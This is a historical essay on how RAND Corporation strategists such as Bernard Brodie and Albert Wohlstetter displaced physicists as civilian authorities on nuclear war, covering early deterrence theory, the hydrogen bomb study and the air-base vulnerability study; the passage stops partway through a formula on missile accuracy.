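# How RAND's civilian strategists displaced physicists as authorities on nuclear war

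## Physicists, RAND and the question of nuclear war, 1945–1950

Nuclear strategy is the study of how a state should build, threaten and use nuclear weapons. In the United States, the first civilian authorities on it were physicists, many of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb. Between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, much of their authority passed to political scientists, economists and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that worked under contract to the US Air Force. These researchers became known as civilian strategists, meaning people without a military career who write on nuclear strategy. While physicists could calculate what a bomb would do to a city, the strategists asked what would lead a government to drop one, and how the placement of bombers and bases might make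 that choice more or less attractive. Historians still dispute how complete the change was and how much it altered war plans.

### What the physicists knew and what they believed

The physicists had standing because they had made the weapon, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from knowing how it worked. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, who wrote that the questions it raised were "not technical questions; they are political and social questions". His colleagues took up those questions at once, founding the Federation of Atomic Scientists and, in Chicago, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Some prominent scientists, including Albert Einstein, called for a world government to protect against atomic war.

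Physicists were qualified to estimate how large an explosion a given bomb design would produce, how far its blast and heat would reach, and whether a new type of bomb was likely to work. They also had convictions, often strong ones, about world government and Soviet intentions, but no special training in either subject.

In practice, physicists' advice on nuclear weapons mixed technical and political judgments. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, a history of RAND's early years, Oppenheimer believed the bomb would be far more destructive than any military purpose might require, and that building it might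 prompt the Soviet Union to do the same. Physicists could estimate how destructive the bomb would be, but whether any military purpose required it depended on targets and war aims, and they could only guess how the Soviet government would respond. Edward Teller, another Manhattan Project physicist, had the same technical knowledge but campaigned for the bomb.

A later dispute shows more clearly that physicists could agree on the technical facts and still disagree about policy. Around 1960, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the RAND physicist Albert Latter showed that a country could muffle a small underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, so that the detection equipment of the day would miss it. Herman Wolk reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962) that scientists unanimously agreed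 the method would work. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had taken part in the talks, still favoured a treaty because he believed that the Soviet side was sincere. Teller opposed one because it would make American security depend on Russian truthfulness.

Wolk concluded that scientists' political insights were no more likely to be right than anyone else's. He was a historian at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that operated its nuclear bombers and, later, its land-based missiles, so he had some interest in discounting the bomb's critics. But his example is sound, since two leading physicists did accept the same technical result and draw opposite policies from it.

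### Operations research

Other wartime scientists had made a bolder claim, that they could improve military decisions on subjects they had never studied. Their work, which the British called operational research and the Americans operations research, used data and mathematics to improve how armed forces used the weapons they already had. The British teams included physicists, chemists, zoologists, economists and others.

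In the spring of 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett joined Coastal Command, the British air command that hunted German submarines, and found that its aircraft were damaging very few of them. Crews set their depth charges, bombs that explode at a chosen depth, for 100 feet. This setting was based on the plausible assumption that a submarine's crew would sight the aircraft about two minutes before the attack and could dive about 100 feet in that time.

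According to American Heritage, Blackett and his colleagues studied the combat records and found that this was true on average but misleading as a guide to action. When a submarine had time to reach 100 feet, the pilot could no longer see where it was and would almost certainly miss. When its crew spotted the aircraft late, the submarine reached only about 25 feet and the pilot could still see where it was, but the charges exploded far below it. Coastal Command had therefore set its charges for attacks that would fail anyway. Once it reset the charges to 25 feet, results improved so much that captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive.

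Blackett could study many real attacks on submarines, and nobody doubted that damaging one was a good result. Analysts of nuclear war had far less evidence. Only two atomic bombs had ever been dropped on cities, both in a country that could not retaliate in kind. Many of the bombers and missiles under discussion had not been built, and people disagreed about what would count as a good outcome of a nuclear war. The study of nuclear war still gained prestige from its association with operations research, but the analysts needed a substitute for combat records.

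### How RAND began

By the end of the war every US Army Air Force unit had its own operations analysis division. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, feared that the divisions' scientists would return to better-paid work in universities and industry once peace came. In November 1944 he asked his chief scientific adviser, Theodore von Kármán, how to keep research going after the war. On 30 September 1945 Frank Collbohm, an engineer at the Douglas Aircraft Company, brought Arnold the company's offer to house a group of civilians who would help plan future weapons.

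Arnold accepted the next day. According to American Heritage, he had 30 million dollars left from his wartime research budget and pledged 10 million of it to the group, enough for several years without pressure for early results. Physics and History's *A Think Tank and a Bureaucracy* (2020) gives the same sum and dates. Arnold accepted an aircraft manufacturer as the group's home, even though the group would advise on which aircraft to buy, because he thought a university unsuitable for secret work and civil service pay too low to attract good people. He also trusted Donald Douglas, the company's president, whose daughter had married his son.

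The group was named Project RAND, for "research and development". Its contract required it to recommend "preferred methods, techniques, and instrumentalities" of air warfare to the Air Force. In a talk around 1955, a RAND speaker explained that both parties understood "preferred" in the economist's sense, as whatever did a given job most cheaply or gave the most capability for a given budget. On that reading, the contract called for economic analysis from the start, even though many of the original staff had come from the aircraft industry.

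Douglas executives came to worry that their connection with RAND would cause conflicts of interest over future aircraft contracts, and on 14 May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation, with initial capital from the Ford Foundation. The Air Force remained its client on unusually loose terms. According to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, the agreement that Arnold had secured let RAND start its own research and turn down Air Force proposals.

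*Early RAND* (Digby, 2001) collects the memories of former staff. One of them, Ed Barlow, recalled how Collbohm, who ran RAND until 1967, understood this freedom. The Air Force was not to tell RAND what to study or what to conclude, but Collbohm wanted no other client, and staff understood that they would not discuss their findings outside Air Force circles. RAND analysts could therefore contradict the Air Force, but only in private. These are fond recollections from an alumni bulletin, though Barlow had little reason to invent the restriction.

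### The social scientists arrive

The idea of hiring social scientists came from the mathematics division. Early in 1947 Olaf Helmer, who held doctorates in mathematics and logic, suggested that military problems also involved questions for economists and political scientists. John Williams, an astronomer by training who headed the division, took up the idea because he was enthusiastic about game theory, the mathematics of choices in which each side's result depends on what the other side does. Applying it to war requires numbers for how much each side values each outcome. Williams knew that mathematicians had no way to find these numbers, and he hoped that economists and social scientists could.

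Collbohm saw little use in the plan at first, and many of the engineers thought social science soft, but Williams persisted. In September 1947 he gathered social scientists for a conference in New York (from the 19th to the 24th, according to American Heritage). The catalogue entry for RAND's verbatim record, *New York Conference of Social Scientists* (1948), describes the meeting as the first step towards a social science programme. Warren Weaver, a RAND consultant from the Rockefeller Foundation, said in his opening address that RAND wanted to know how far it could find useful numerical measures of the "military worth" of a gadget, a tactic or a strategy, so that one could compare it with the alternatives. He was proposing to judge a strategy in the same way as a piece of equipment, which went well beyond Blackett's work on depth charges.

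General Curtis LeMay, who then oversaw RAND for the Air Force, approved two new divisions, social science and economics. Charles Hitch, an economist who had assessed bomb damage during the war, headed the economics division. By about 1955 RAND had seven divisions; the other five were aircraft, electronics, mathematics, missiles and nuclear physics.

### The electronic door

The physics division started early in 1948 with three people: its director David Griggs, Ernst Plesset and Sam Cohen. They were set apart by their access to data on atomic weapons, which required a special clearance from the AEC. The AEC had refused RAND these clearances until July 1947, when LeMay pressured it, and even then only a few analysts received them. For security, an electronic door separated the physicists from every other division. This conflicted with Williams's hopes for RAND. According to RAND, when he planned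 its new headquarters, he wanted the building to make chance meetings more likely.

RAND's physicists got on poorly with its social scientists and economists. According to American Heritage, the physicists held that designing a bomb was real science and that analysis was peripheral at best. Many of the social scientists and economists thought the physicists arrogant, ignorant of politics and too ready to believe that hardware could solve any problem. They also thought that so much secrecy was bad for scholarship. American Heritage quotes nobody by name for either opinion, and the two groups still worked together, for example on a secret study of the hydrogen bomb in 1951–52. RAND's physicists were unrepresentative of their profession, since they sided with Teller against Oppenheimer.

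RAND had a more considered argument against relying on any one profession. The speaker, in about 1955, told his audience that people rightly trust a man's intuition in his own field, but that many of RAND's problems were so broad "that no one can be called expert". A choice between bomber forces might depend on engine performance, supply lines, enemy tactics and foreign policy, and on how these affected one another. A mixed team using a common method could perhaps judge such questions better than one person.

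This is a fair objection to a physicist who goes from estimating the size of an explosion to judging the Soviet government's intentions, but it applies equally to an economist who does the same. It also suited RAND, whose business was supplying mixed teams. And it leaves open how anyone could tell whether a team was right when no war had tested its answer.

Outside RAND, physicists kept their own routes to government. From 1948, a few dozen leading scientists, most of them physicists, met for two or three months at a time in Summer Studies, each devoted to a single defence problem. According to *Scientists, Security, and Lessons from the Cold War* in Physics Today, one of these studies produced the idea for the DEW Line, the chain of radar stations across the Arctic. In *Social Science and the Cold War*, Lawrence Freedman describes the president's committee of science advisers, a later body,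 as the main practical channel for non-military expertise on nuclear weapons policy. If he is right, the strategists never displaced the physicists from the White House.

### Four strategists

Four men became the best known of the civilian strategists, and most of their important work came after 1950. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist, had edited *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), an early book on what the atomic bomb meant for war, and had advised the Air Force chief of staff on targets before he joined RAND's social science division. Albert Wohlstetter had trained as a mathematical logician and made his name with studies of how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers on the ground. Thomas Schelling was an economist whose ideas, Freedman notes, grew out of trade policy and the theory of oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each must guess what the others will do.

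Herman Kahn, who became notorious for *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), had trained in physics and came to RAND as a physicist. His career shows that the change was one of method as much as of profession. Kahn and Bethe had the same kind of education, but Bethe based his case for a test ban partly on his face-to-face talks with Soviet scientists, while Kahn argued from imagined wars and estimates of what each side would lose in them.

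### The basic terms

The strategists also brought a vocabulary. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making a potential attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the other side has attacked, usually aimed at its forces. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive a first strike to retaliate.

If a country keeps 100 bombers on five airfields, and its enemy can destroy all five in a surprise attack, the enemy has a reason to strike before the bombers can take off and do terrible damage. Thirty bombers in shelters that would survive the same attack are a better deterrent. On this view, the danger depends on what would be left after an attack and on what each government expects the other to do, and a physicist's figures for blast and heat are only one input. RAND's *Our History* lists helping to make Air Force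 bombers able to survive a surprise attack among RAND's main contributions to the Cold War.

Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's military forces rather than its cities. By the mid-1950s, Digby recalled, Wohlstetter and Kahn were attracted to the idea that counterforce, air defences and shelters had similar strategic effects. Each reduced the damage a Soviet attack could do, and so reduced the Soviet Union's incentive to attack. But bombers able to destroy an enemy's forces on the ground are also what a country would need for a first strike, and Soviet planners could not be sure which purpose the Americans had in mind.

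## Argument from first principles: Brodie and the idea of deterrence

When the United States bombed Hiroshima, Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old Yale professor who wrote about naval warfare. Within days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he put sea power aside and began work on a book about nuclear strategy. He wrote the book, *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), with Wolfers and other colleagues at the Yale Institute of International Studies. With almost no atomic attacks to study, Brodie stated his assumptions about the bomb, gave his reasons for them, and worked out what a sensible government would do if they were true.

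Frederick Dunn, the institute's director, used the introduction to claim the subject for political scientists. He thought the physicists had done a service by alarming the public but were perhaps too inclined to expect mechanical answers, since they found such answers in their own field. He wrote that controlling the bomb was a political problem and belonged to experts in political relationships.

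### Eight premises

Brodie's draft of February 1946, a copy of which belonged to General Dwight Eisenhower, started from eight premises. Some were based on physicists' public statements, and others drew little on physics.

| Premise | Main support | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| One to ten bombs can destroy any city | Damage at Hiroshima; Oppenheimer's estimate that the Nagasaki bomb could have levelled ten square miles | Physics |
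| No adequate defence exists or is likely | Scientists knew of no countermeasure; wartime defences always let some missiles through | Physics and military history |
| Existing aircraft can carry atomic bombs much further than they can usefully carry ordinary ones | A single bomb justifies a long flight, even a one-way flight | Air operations |
| A superior air force cannot guarantee safety | Outnumbered air forces had reached their targets in the war | Military history |
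| Having more bombs does not guarantee superiority | Once the main cities have gone, extra bombs add little | Economic reasoning |
| Sabotage is a limited danger | Bombs are heavy and complex, and the discovery of one would expose the plot | Physics and police work |
| Uranium is plentiful enough | Ore deposits; the chemist Harold Urey's estimate that 10,000 bombs were possible | Geology and physics |
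| Other powers will be able to make bombs within five to ten years | Scientists abroad already knew the basic theory | Physics, plus a guess about foreign industry |

The physicists could say that no known device would disarm a bomb on its way to a target. Brodie argued from the V-1 attacks on London that ordinary defences would also be of little use against atomic bombs. On 28 August 1944, the defenders' best day, 101 of the German flying bombs approached England and only four reached the city. Brodie observed that if those four had been atomic bombs, the survivors would not have thought the defence a success.

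General Arnold had argued that atomic bombers could be certain of success only with air superiority, partly because each bomb was too expensive to waste. Brodie replied that the price would fall. Oppenheimer expected a bomb to cost about a million dollars, less than the price of two B-17 bombers. A country with 5,000 bombs that needed to land 500 of them could therefore lose nine out of ten. Brodie also argued that if 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck either side's economy, it would matter little that one side had 6,000.

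Brodie used the scientists' figures but judged their conclusions for himself. Urey had reportedly warned that an enemy could cripple American defences by leaving twenty bombs in trunks at twenty railway stations. Brodie thought this a poor plan, because finding one trunk would give the country the clearest possible warning.

Brodie was less successful at forecasting the bomb's future power. A bomb's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its energy, so a bomb has to be 1,000 times as powerful to reach ten times as far. From this and the difficulty of assembling larger amounts of uranium or plutonium, he concluded that bombs were unlikely to become enormously more powerful. He calculated that a bomb would need about 600 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb to destroy everything within ten miles. According to American Heritage, the first hydrogen bomb, tested in November 1952,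 released 12 megatons (the energy of 12 million tons of TNT), or 600 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb. Brodie was right about the cube-root rule, but he was reasoning about fission bombs and did not foresee fusion weapons.

### Why an attack would not pay

By themselves, the premises seemed to favour whoever struck first. Oppenheimer had said so in November 1945, when he called the bomb "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie replied in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), his second chapter in the book, that this was true only if the attacker would not need to fear retaliation, an assumption Oppenheimer had not stated.

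Brodie argued that an attacker that had to fear retaliation would gain little by destroying the enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing its own. It might evacuate its people in time, but not its factories. Even a certain victory would bring far worse damage than Germany had just suffered, and Brodie thought no victory was worth that. Retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attack. A good chance of it would be enough, as would the attacker's mere belief in that chance, since, as Brodie wrote, "the prediction is more important than the fact."

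Brodie concluded that the first step in American security was to guarantee that the country could retaliate after an attack. The military establishment had until then existed chiefly to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He credited the economist Jacob Viner with the idea that surprise might count for less than people assumed, so even this founding text of nuclear strategy drew on economics.

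Brodie argued that after an atomic attack the country would have no working factories to make weapons and no time to train recruits, so it would have to fight with what it already had. He wanted the retaliatory force spread over many sites away from the cities, with its bombs underground and its own communications. Its commander should be free to act once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, since the government might be dead. Brodie did not discuss the risk that the commander could be mistaken about the attack.

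Dunn applied similar reasoning to disarmament. If every country gave up its bombs, a country that secretly kept or built a few would have a monopoly, so the reward for cheating would grow as disarmament became more complete. He still wanted a treaty and inspections, but he thought the fear of retaliation would be a strong safeguard for them. People who saw world government as the only remedy did not welcome this argument. One of them, University of Chicago president Robert Hutchins, published a critical review of the book in the New York Times in June 1946, as Zellen recounts in *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* (2015). Time magazine called the book the best overall job yet on the bomb's political implications.

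Brodie's reply to Oppenheimer is logically sound. He could show without new facts that a weapon suited to surprise does not favour the attacker if the victim can hit back. But argument alone could not establish how much of the retaliatory force would survive. That depended on where the bombers were, how much warning they would get and how accurately the enemy could aim. In the 1950s, RAND's analysts found that American bombers were much more exposed than Brodie's prescription allowed.

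The argument also depends on what an enemy government would believe, and Brodie had very little evidence about that. He admitted that people had dreaded war in the 1930s more than perhaps ever before, and that war had come anyway. He attributed this to irresponsible dictators and their general staffs, who had expected aggression to bring them few losses. If so, convincing the generals that aggression would be ruinous might be enough to prevent it, even if their ruler was reckless. This is a reasonable reading of one case, but it is not evidence about the Soviet leadership.

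Brodie also saw that two countries deterred from attacking each other might still quarrel over weaker neighbours and drift into war. Once fighting began, each would fear that the other was about to use the bomb, and that fear might lead one of them to use it first. Deterrence as he described it works better against a government coolly planning an attack than against a frightened one. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014), he made some wrong predictions but nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future.

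### A model in economics

Brodie was already reasoning somewhat like an economist in 1946. Some planners wanted to rebuild American cities as long ribbons so that one bomb would destroy less, and some of them estimated the cost at 300 billion dollars. Brodie compared a city three miles square with one nine miles long and a mile wide. One well-aimed bomb could largely destroy the square city, and three could destroy the ribbon. The two extra bombs would cost the attacker almost nothing compared with moving a city.

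In "Strategy as a Science", published in the journal *World Politics* in 1949, Brodie proposed that students of strategy should learn from economists, who had a developed theory of how to get the most from limited resources. Military officers learned short lists of "principles of war", such as surprise and the concentration of force, but these were too general to settle a choice between two expensive weapons.

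The comparison helps less when the goal is in dispute. A business can express most of its results in money, but a destroyed city or a small reduction in the chance of war has no market price. Economics does not show what value to give them.

### The hydrogen bomb study

Two years later Brodie was at RAND, studying a new weapon, the hydrogen bomb. Ernst Plesset, who by then ran the physics division, had learned in 1951 from his friend Teller and other contacts that such a bomb looked feasible. He persuaded Collbohm and the director of Los Alamos to let a small RAND team study what it would mean. Plesset chose Charles Hitch to estimate the damage to the Soviet economy, Jim Lipp, the head of the missiles division, to study the bomb's use in a European war, and Brodie to consider strategy. The team began work in December 1951.

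According to American Heritage, Plesset and other physicists drew circles to scale, showing how far the blast, heat and radiation from bombs of one to twenty megatons would reach. His three collaborators laid the circles over maps of cities, industrial areas and battlefields. A bomb of five or ten megatons would kill people across 50 square miles, and cause severe burns and topple buildings across 300. Fifty-five bombs of 20 megatons would wipe out the 50 largest Soviet cities and kill about 35 million people, even if the inhabitants had Second World War-style shelters. When Hitch and Brodie looked for attacks that would damage the most important industry while killing as few people as possible, they still estimated ten or eleven million deaths.

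Lipp found that using the bombs on European battlefields would kill nearly two million people even in the best case. He left the project after three weeks. Hitch went home every evening and shut himself in his study.

The circles and maps showed how many people the weapon might kill, but not whether the United States should build it. Plesset, Hitch and Brodie agreed with hardly any discussion that it had to, because the Soviet Union could probably build one too. They examined this judgment less than any other, although it was their most important one on policy.

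In early 1952 the team took its findings to Washington, where Plesset briefed the secretaries of defense and state and a RAND vice-president briefed President Truman. According to American Heritage, the briefings helped win approval for the hydrogen bomb and for a second weapons laboratory, which Teller wanted. They may deserve less credit for the bomb, since Truman had ordered work on it to continue in January 1950. But Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had opposed the weapon and changed his mind after hearing how powerful and cheap it would be. Plesset's and Hitch's figures stunned their audiences, but few listeners accepted Brodie's main conclusion that bombing Soviet cities no longer served any purpose.

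### Sparing cities

Brodie had begun to move towards that conclusion a year earlier, while reviewing target plans for the Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg. He decided that indiscriminate attacks on Soviet cities would achieve little militarily and would provoke the Soviet Union to destroy American cities in return. He thought it better to hit some other targets, leave the cities standing and keep weapons in reserve. The United States could then threaten to destroy the cities unless the Soviet government backed down. Because it still had cities to lose, that government would have a reason to hold back and perhaps to negotiate.

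In 1946 Brodie's theory had been about preventing war, and he had expected any atomic attack to involve hundreds or thousands of bombs from the start. Now he was asking how threats might limit a war that had already begun. His RAND colleagues later developed the idea into a strategy of counterforce attacks that avoided cities, which Robert McNamara adopted for a time as secretary of defense.

The hydrogen bomb strengthened Brodie's case for restraint. It could miss by two miles and still destroy almost any target, so the difficulty now was deciding what not to hit. Brodie had also come to accept the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that violence in war should be in proportion to its political aim. No aim could justify an exchange of hydrogen bombs, which Brodie called "national suicide".

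Because Brodie expected the Soviet army to remain larger than the West's in Europe, he suggested using nuclear weapons against troops instead. Oppenheimer had reached much the same conclusion in the autumn of 1951 in Project Vista, a study at the California Institute of Technology. The two men had talked at least three times that February, but according to American Heritage, it is unclear whether either influenced the other.

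Sparing cities would work only if the other side noticed the restraint and returned it. A Soviet government would have had to distinguish a limited attack from the start of a total one, amid great destruction and with damaged communications. The team's own figures made this look doubtful, since they put deaths at ten million even when an attack on industry was planned to limit casualties. Soviet leaders would not have seen that as restraint. An attack confined to remote military targets might have killed far fewer people, but whether Soviet leaders replied in kind would still have depended on their beliefs.

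### Brodie's doubts about his field

In *Scientific Progress and Political Science* (1956), a paper for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Brodie gave four main reasons why so few political scientists worked on such questions. Secrecy kept scholars away, though he thought it mattered least, because the public information needed to judge policy far outweighed the secret information. Civilians exaggerated how mysterious military knowledge was. Most political scientists lacked the equivalent of a good high-school physics course. And their profession still tended to think it slightly disreputable to study war itself, rather than its causes or ways to prevent it.

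He thought political scientists could correct these faults, but he was more pessimistic about proof. He argued that the hardest policy questions could not be researched directly, and that historical comparisons became less useful as the situation became more novel. A political scientist advising on such questions could not offer proof that satisfied even himself, so others would have to accept or reject his opinion according to their own intuitions about his abilities.

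This is a striking admission from someone whose profession was gaining authority on nuclear war. Brodie still thought political scientists were likely to have sounder intuitions about policy than physicists, because they study it as part of their work, while physicists criticise it as citizens. He also argued that trained experts who disagree expose the gaps in one another's facts and logic. That is a good defence of open debate, but it applies poorly to work like the hydrogen bomb study, which four men carried out in secret and presented to officials who had no rival study to compare it with.

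By then Brodie had also expressed doubts about mathematics. He admired how easily young economists used it but, with the exception of statistics, described the few attempts he had seen to bring its symbols into political science as "forced, perverse, and usually ludicrous".

In *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), Brodie brought together his own work and that of his colleagues. Two scholars quoted by Zellen called the book a synthesis of the main strategic ideas since 1945, and the first detailed explanation of why deterrence was necessary and what forces it required. Brodie's central claim had not changed since 1946, but he could now draw on a decade of RAND studies of how forces might survive an attack. The chapter "Strategy Wears a Dollar Sign" dealt with the costs of defence, which his 1949 article had said strategists should consider.

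Brodie's criticism grew sharper after he left RAND in 1966. In "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" (*Foreign Policy*, winter 1971) and his book *War and Politics* (1973), he complained, with the Vietnam War particularly in mind, that many of the economists and systems analysts who had come to lead the field knew little history and had poor political judgment. Some of this may have been personal, since Zellen describes Herman Kahn as a colleague who became a rival and suggests that several of Brodie's peers had more influence than he did during his lifetime. But the criticism fits what Brodie had said in 1956, before the war and before most of those peers were famous.

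Brodie remained interested in how people received his first argument. In a late essay, whose opening AbeBooks reproduces, he quoted the passage about averting wars and noted that other writers had recently cited it, usually with approval but in one conspicuous case with strong disapproval.

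## Systems analysis: the air-base study and the vulnerability of bombers

Brodie argued that retaliation would deter an attack, but could not say how many American bombers would be left to retaliate. RAND's analysts tried to calculate the number using systems analysis, which compares alternative future forces by their cost and effect. Wohlstetter (1968), in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, traced the method to wartime operations research and thought the two differed mainly in degree. Blackett had worked with existing weapons, while a systems analyst looked ten years or so ahead, when the Air Force might have different aircraft, bases and even aims.

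### Paxson's bombers

According to Wohlstetter, the name "systems analysis" came from Edwin Paxson, the RAND mathematician who led the first large study of this kind. In 1950 Paxson's team reported on which bomber the Air Force should build for an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. The team compared a great many combinations of aircraft, bombs and tactics to find which would do the most damage at a given cost, and recommended large fleets of cheap turboprop aircraft. The Air Force wanted fast jets and rejected the advice.

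Analysts call the measure by which they rank their options the criterion, and changing it can change which option ranks first. Suppose a budget will buy either 100 slow bombers or 40 fast ones, and every bomber that gets through destroys one target. If half of the slow bombers and nine-tenths of the fast ones get through, the slow force destroys 50 targets and the fast force 36, so the slow force destroys more targets per dollar. But the slow force loses 50 crews and the fast force loses four, so the fast force destroys nine times as many targets per crew lost.

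Both calculations are correct. An Air Force led by pilots could fairly object to any criterion that included money but not crews, although a general who simply liked fast aircraft would have objected too.

The Air Force had its own trouble deciding what it wanted from a bomber. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, a lecture for a RAND course, Wohlstetter (1958) described how the purpose of the B-36, a very long-range bomber, kept changing. The Army's air planners conceived it in April 1941 in case Britain fell and they had to attack Germany from across the Atlantic. By 1943 Britain was safe, and the B-36 had become insurance against failure in the Pacific island campaign and then, after the war, against failure to obtain foreign bases. Meanwhile officers argued over range, speed and altitude, and a designer could improve any one of these only by giving up some of the others. Maximising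 just one would not have helped. The longest-range aircraft engineers could then have built might have flown 7,500 nautical miles and back, but it would hardly have done a useful military job.

### Four distances

RAND began its study of air bases in the summer of 1951, in response to questions from the Air Staff. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), usually known by its report number, R-266, gave the full results. It took the bombers of 1956–61 as given and compared places to base them.

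About 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, including a reconnaissance version, made up most of the planned force. A B-47 could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling, but the targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the United States. The Air Force had therefore planned to keep most of the bombers on 30 American bases in peacetime and move them to a network of about 70 overseas bases once a war began. Wohlstetter and his colleagues judged any such network by four distances.

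They started with the distance from base to target because it affected cost so strongly. Refuelling B-47s from tanker aircraft to reach targets 3,600 nautical miles away would cost three times as much as flying them at their normal range, rising to five times as much at 4,200 miles and ten times at 5,200. Refuelling on the ground was much cheaper, since the equipment and support for a refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of bombers.

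The distance from a base to good entry points into Soviet airspace affected how many bombers Soviet fighters would shoot down. The analysts expected the Soviet Union to have more day fighters than night fighters in 1956, so bombers would be safer arriving in the dark. Bombers coming from the south could do this in summer with little or no detour, but the short routes from America came in over the north, where summer nights are short.

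Running a wing from a main base overseas cost over 50 per cent more than running it from home, but once a base was overseas, extra distance from the source of supply added little to the cost in peacetime.

The fourth distance was from the base to the places from which the enemy could attack it. A base close to Soviet targets was cheap to operate, but it was also close to Soviet airfields and therefore dangerous to occupy.

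### The bombers on the ground

Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a single mass attack in 1956, with 120 bombs aimed at SAC, could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers on their American bases. With adequate warning, the loss would fall below 20 per cent because crews could fly the aircraft away. In a force of 1,600, more than 1,280 bombers would then survive, compared with 240 to 400 without adequate warning. These totals are rough because they include reconnaissance aircraft and assume that the whole force was at its American bases.

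A hundred and twenty bombs would be four for each of the 30 bases, none of which was built to withstand an atomic attack. The analysts expected one 40-kiloton bomb, dropped with ordinary accuracy, to destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft, buildings and supplies in the open. The bombers' survival therefore depended mainly on being away from the base when the bomb fell, and many American bases were too near the edge of the planned radar network to get even marginal warning.

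The team wanted SAC to practise getting its bombers off the ground quickly. It proposed an automatic alarm triggered by a running statistical count of unidentified aircraft on the radar screens, with a threshold low enough that chance alone might send the bombers up two or three times a year. It also wanted SAC to separate the plan for saving the bombers from the plan for sending them to attack, so that a false alarm would waste some fuel and sleep but would not start a war.

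Evacuation would not work at most overseas bases. Five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor and a submarine could launch an attack with almost no warning. Building more bases and spreading the bombers among them would help for a while, but the Soviet Union could build another bomb for each new base.

Better radar, more interceptors, blast protection and wider parking would help too. A package of these measures raised the cost of each bomber by 30 per cent and lowered the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 per cent, implying that the share of bombers surviving doubled. On a fixed budget the Air Force would buy about 23 per cent fewer bombers, which an officer who counted only bombers bought would have called a waste of money, but it would have about 50 per cent more left after an attack.

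Wohlstetter and colleagues still preferred not to keep bombers overseas for long. In the system they recommended, bombers would be based in the United States and stop at an overseas base on the way to the target, for only two or three hours if the base was near Soviet territory. There would be many more of these bases than the traffic required, and the bombers would use them irregularly, so an enemy that bombed one would probably find no bombers there.

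### An enemy that adapts

The team compared four base systems, using the same bomber in each.

| Base system | How the bombers would fight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | From airfields near the Soviet Union | Middling against a small Soviet attack; much more expensive as the attack grew |
| Intermediate overseas bases | From airfields further back | Worst, with long flights and little extra safety from atomic attack |
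| American bases, refuelling in the air | From home, with tankers | Low losses on the ground, but very expensive |
| American bases, refuelling on the ground | From home, with short stops overseas | Cheapest, and little affected by the size of the Soviet attack |

For a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets, the air-refuelled system cost 320 per cent as much as the ground-refuelled one, even under assumptions that favoured it. The analysts assumed it would hold back some bombers on each strike to save on tankers, which was the cheapest way to run it, and they left out the cost of any bombers lost to failed mid-air refuelling.

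In that first comparison, Soviet fighters were spread evenly. In later comparisons, Wohlstetter and his colleagues let the Soviet side respond. If American bombers took the short northern routes, Soviet commanders would move their fighters north and shoot down more of them. Bombers using bases around the edge of the Soviet Union could come from many directions, so Soviet commanders would have to spread their fighters out again.

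They also varied the Soviet attack. Against an attack on SAC with 30 bombs and 200 bombers, the advanced overseas system ranked between the two systems based in America. Against 120 bombs and 400 bombers, its cost rose to that of the air-refuelled system.

The team admitted that it had no reliable knowledge of what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956, and American estimates of Soviet forces in this period were often wrong. This uncertainty seriously weakens the figure of 75 to 85 per cent, which assumes a Soviet force able to deliver most of the bombs. It matters less for the recommendation of ground refuelling, which came first at both levels of attack, because the case for it did not depend on a correct estimate of the number of Soviet bombs.

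The idea was only partly RAND's. The team wrote that the Air Force already planned to operate its heavy bombers in much the same way, had adopted refuelling bases for some medium bombers and was moving closer to the recommended system. RAND's contribution was to show how the distances affected one another, and how much money and how many aircraft were at stake.

### Missiles and shelters

Evacuation needs warning, and a ballistic missile would give almost none. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, wrote that radar near the targets might give two and a half to three minutes' notice, which they thought would "barely permit even prayer." They estimated that about 150 Soviet intercontinental missiles could destroy over 80 per cent of the strategic bombers, even if the Air Force carried out all its own plans and all of RAND's recommendations for the 1950s.

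Their answer was to put the bombers in underground shelters, because early missiles would be inaccurate. The reasoning uses two distances. The lethal radius, R, is how far from an explosion the target is still destroyed. The circular error probable, C, is the radius of the circle in which half of the missiles will land. The chance that one missile destroys a small target is then

1 − (1/2)^((R/C)²)

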